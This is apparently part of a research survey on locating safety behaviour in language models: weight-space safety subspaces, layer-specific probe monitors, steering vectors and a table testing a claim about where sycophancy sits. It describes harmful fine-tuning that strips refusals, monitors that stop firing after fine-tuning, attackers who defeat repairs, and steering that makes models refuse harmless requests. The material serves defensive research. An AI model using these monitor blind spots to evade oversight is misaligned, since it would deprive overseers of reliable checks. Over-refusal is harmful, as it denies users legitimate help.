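Some defenses protect directions in the weights instead of layers. If W_0 holds a base model's weights and W_A those of its safety-trained version, the difference

Δ_A = W_A − W_0

contains everything that safety training changed. A standard matrix method (singular value decomposition) sorts this change into perpendicular directions, from the largest to the smallest. The top k directions form a candidate "safety subspace". Let P_k be the projection onto it. Any later update Δ_T then splits into two parts:

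Δ_T = P_k Δ_T + (I − P_k) Δ_T

If the subspace were specific to safety, deleting the part of an update that lies inside it should remove harmful learning and spare useful learning.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models, using a training set of mostly math problems with some harmful examples mixed in. Deleting the part of the weight change inside the subspace reduced harmfulness no faster than deleting random directions did, and it reduced math ability more. When they kept only the part inside, models trained on purely useful data became more useful, and models trained on purely harmful data became more harmful, than when they kept random directions. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general. When they repeated the weight tests one layer at a time, they found no layer where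 safety could be separated from useful learning.

*AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, supports the use of such directions. It found that moving a model's weights along the difference between safe and unaligned weights largely preserved safety, whereas moving them perpendicular to that difference quickly compromised it. This finding and the earlier one about subspaces can both hold, because *AsFT* describes a single line through weight space, and a subspace of top directions contains many other directions, including harmful ones.

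Ponkshe and colleagues' claim about activations is harder to accept as stated. They found that the main directions along which activations vary overlap about as much between harmful and useful prompts as between two sets of harmful prompts. But suppose both kinds of prompt vary by 10 units in the same two dimensions and differ by a constant 1 unit in a third. Their main subspaces are then identical, yet a probe on the third dimension separates them perfectly. The overlap test is therefore evidence against a region reserved for harmful prompts, but not against a single direction that distinguishes them from useful ones, which many other experiments have found.

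Lee and colleagues report a case where directions in the weights did help. Removing the two largest directions from a harmful update restored refusal to 76–100% in four models, while removing two random directions never raised it above 26%. But after longer training, the same repair recovered only 35% of Llama's original refusal rate, and an attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely. A detector meant to warn of such failures caught 3 of 14.

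### A monitor at one layer

A monitor can give accurate readings and still miss a safety failure if it is in the wrong location. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) trained two probes on each of two models, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model will refuse it. After fine-tuning had damaged the models' safety, the harm probe still scored 0.98 in both, while the refusal probe's score collapsed. An engineer watching only the harm probe would have seen nothing wrong, because the models still computed whether a request was harmful but no longer acted on it.

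A probe may also still rank prompts correctly after its alarm stops working. Suppose harmful prompts score 2, harmless ones score −2, and the alarm goes off above 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC remains a perfect 1. But the harmful prompts now score −1, so the alarm never goes off.

Lee and colleagues measured this kind of shift by training probes on six intact models at several depths and applying them unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.995. But with the old alarm threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests, on a task where guessing would typically get about half right. Adjusting the threshold on harmless prompts helped in some tests, but accuracy still ranged from 45% to 97%. The surviving signal may not have come from safety training. Base models without that training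 separated the same prompts almost as well, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of about 0.84.

Reading several layers seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on how far the layers' errors agree. If two layers separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the separation d′ by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

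A probe with d′ = 2 has an AUC of 0.92 if its scores are normally distributed. Averaging two such probes raises the AUC to 0.98 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.93 if the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.9. Neighboring layers share most of their residual stream, so averaging their probes probably gives a result closer to 0.93. Layers further apart, or probes for different things, should add more. Averaging also does not correct a shift that affects every layer in the same direction.

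The newest results on honesty don't yet settle how many layers to read. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained four designs of falsehood probe on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on sabotage by AI agents. The probes outperformed the other monitors on two of the three largest models. On the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, where two designs reached 0.98 and two probe ensembles reached 0.89 and 0.94. Combining probes therefore didn't always produce a better monitor. Model size mattered more than design, as every design did far worse on the smallest model in each family. But the paper compared whole designs, and a fair test of extra layers would change only the number of layers.

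Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken monitors that are themselves language models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning safety classifiers this way raised the rate of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. Activations drifted mostly in the last third of the layers, which the paper interprets as evidence that safety representations are located late. But each layer adds its output to a running sum, so drift can build up with depth regardless of which layers' weights changed. The location of the drift is therefore weak evidence about where the damage started.

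### Steering at one depth

Steering at a poorly chosen layer can be mistaken for steering too weakly. If steering at a late layer has little effect, people will naturally strengthen it, which disturbs more of the model's behavior.

*PatchBench* (2026) tested a refusal vector added to every prompt across the middle half of a model's layers. The model refused harmful prompts at high rates, but its answers to harmless ones were noticeably worse. The vector came from pairs of examples with the same prompt, one ending in refusal and the other in compliance, so it mostly represents refusal and contains little information about harm.

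Over-refusal matters more in deployment than in a balanced test, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and steering raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95% for harmful requests and from 1% to 4% for harmless ones. The model then refuses 15 more harmful requests and about 3,000 more harmless ones. Steering only when a monitor detects harm would prevent most of the extra refusals of harmless requests, as long as the monitor works.

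Steering can also change behaviors that nobody thought to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors changed the others in three models. Similarity between the behaviors' directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. Similarity does sometimes matter. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering vectors made for other purposes partly overlap with the refusal direction and can make attacks more or less likely to succeed.

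The right steering strength depends on the setting too. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a strength calibrated in single-turn chat doesn't carry over when the model works as an agent. Each language also needs its own test, because a model can represent harm similarly in English and Hindi and still refuse less reliably in one of them. The choice of layer can reverse an intervention's effect. *SLDR* (2026) found that scaling up some layers increases refusal, while scaling up others reduces it.

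Engineers can intervene usefully without finding the true location. When a correction at layer 22 of Llama reduced over-refusal, the same correction one layer away did nearly as well, and tuning random heads gave most of the benefit of pinpoint tuning. If an intervention at layer 15 improves complete replies to realistic requests without unacceptable side effects, it is useful whether or not layer 15 has a special role. The location claim matters when someone relies on it for cases they haven't tested, such as a determined attack or the next round of fine-tuning.

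### Does spreading safety training make it sturdier?

Spreading safety training over several layers avoids relying on a single location, but targeting every layer can work less well than targeting a few. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), training that targeted layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 together produced 96.8% safe replies and did better than targeting any one of them. Targeting all 26 layers lowered the figure to 92.4%, which the paper attributes to noise from layers that carry no information about safety. These results don't show whether the training's effects would survive later fine-tuning.

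More copies might not help, though, because fine-tuning can act before or after all of them. In the toy model, layers 12 and 16 can each compensate for damage to the other, but losing the harm signal from layer 8 or lowering the score after layer 16 makes both ineffective.

When Lee and colleagues froze all but four layers at one end of the network, harmful training still reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. With only the last one or two layers trainable, two OLMo models kept 33–96% of their refusals, while the other four kept almost none. A defense that depends on location would therefore have to cover nearly the whole network, and its effect would vary between models. Other methods try to make safety training harder to undo, for instance by removing harmful representations from every layer. To show that covering many layers is what helps, researchers would have to compare versions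 that cover few and many layers, give both the same amount of training, and then fine-tune both in the same way. The freezing experiments don't include this comparison.

### Checking a location claim

Suppose a company reports that sycophancy is in layer 14 of its 32-layer assistant. A probe there is 97% accurate, and steering at that layer lowers agreement with users' wrong opinions from 60% to 20%, as measured by the first token of each answer. All the results in this table are invented.

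| Check | Result | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name the claim type | The evidence is a probe and a push | Sycophancy is readable at layer 14, and a push there is sufficient to reduce it |
| Optimize an edit of the same size at other sites | Agreement falls to 17–24% at eight other layers between 9 and 17 | Layer 14 is one of nine good places to intervene |
| Ablate jointly | Agreement is 57% without layer 14, 58% without layer 17, and 31% without both | Layer 14 isn't necessary by itself, and layer 17 can largely replace it |
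| Vary the dose | Half the push gives 41%; twice the push gives 12%, but the model now rejects 30% of correct opinions instead of 6% | The push is useful only up to some strength below double |
| Change the prompt form and the model | After "are you sure?", answer changes fall only from 45% to 42%; in another model the best layer is 21 | The result covers stated opinions in one model |
| Measure full replies | Agreement falls from 60% to 35% | More than a third of the apparent benefit is gone |

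The joint ablation is the easiest result to misread. Here the separate losses add up to 5 points and the joint loss is 29, as expected if the components back each other up. *Gotta Catch them all* reports the opposite pattern for six sycophancy heads. Removing them together did much less damage than the sum of the separate removals. The paper interprets this as the heads compensating for one another, but the pattern would more naturally be explained by the heads performing successive steps of one process.

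Lee and colleagues would also test a defense against an attacker who knows which layers the company protects. They insist on scoring harmless requests too, because one of their repairs made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones.

The company could still ship the push at layer 14, but it would have to describe the push as lowering agreement with stated wrong opinions from 60% to 35% in this model. It would have no grounds to expect that freezing layer 14 would keep sycophancy from coming back.
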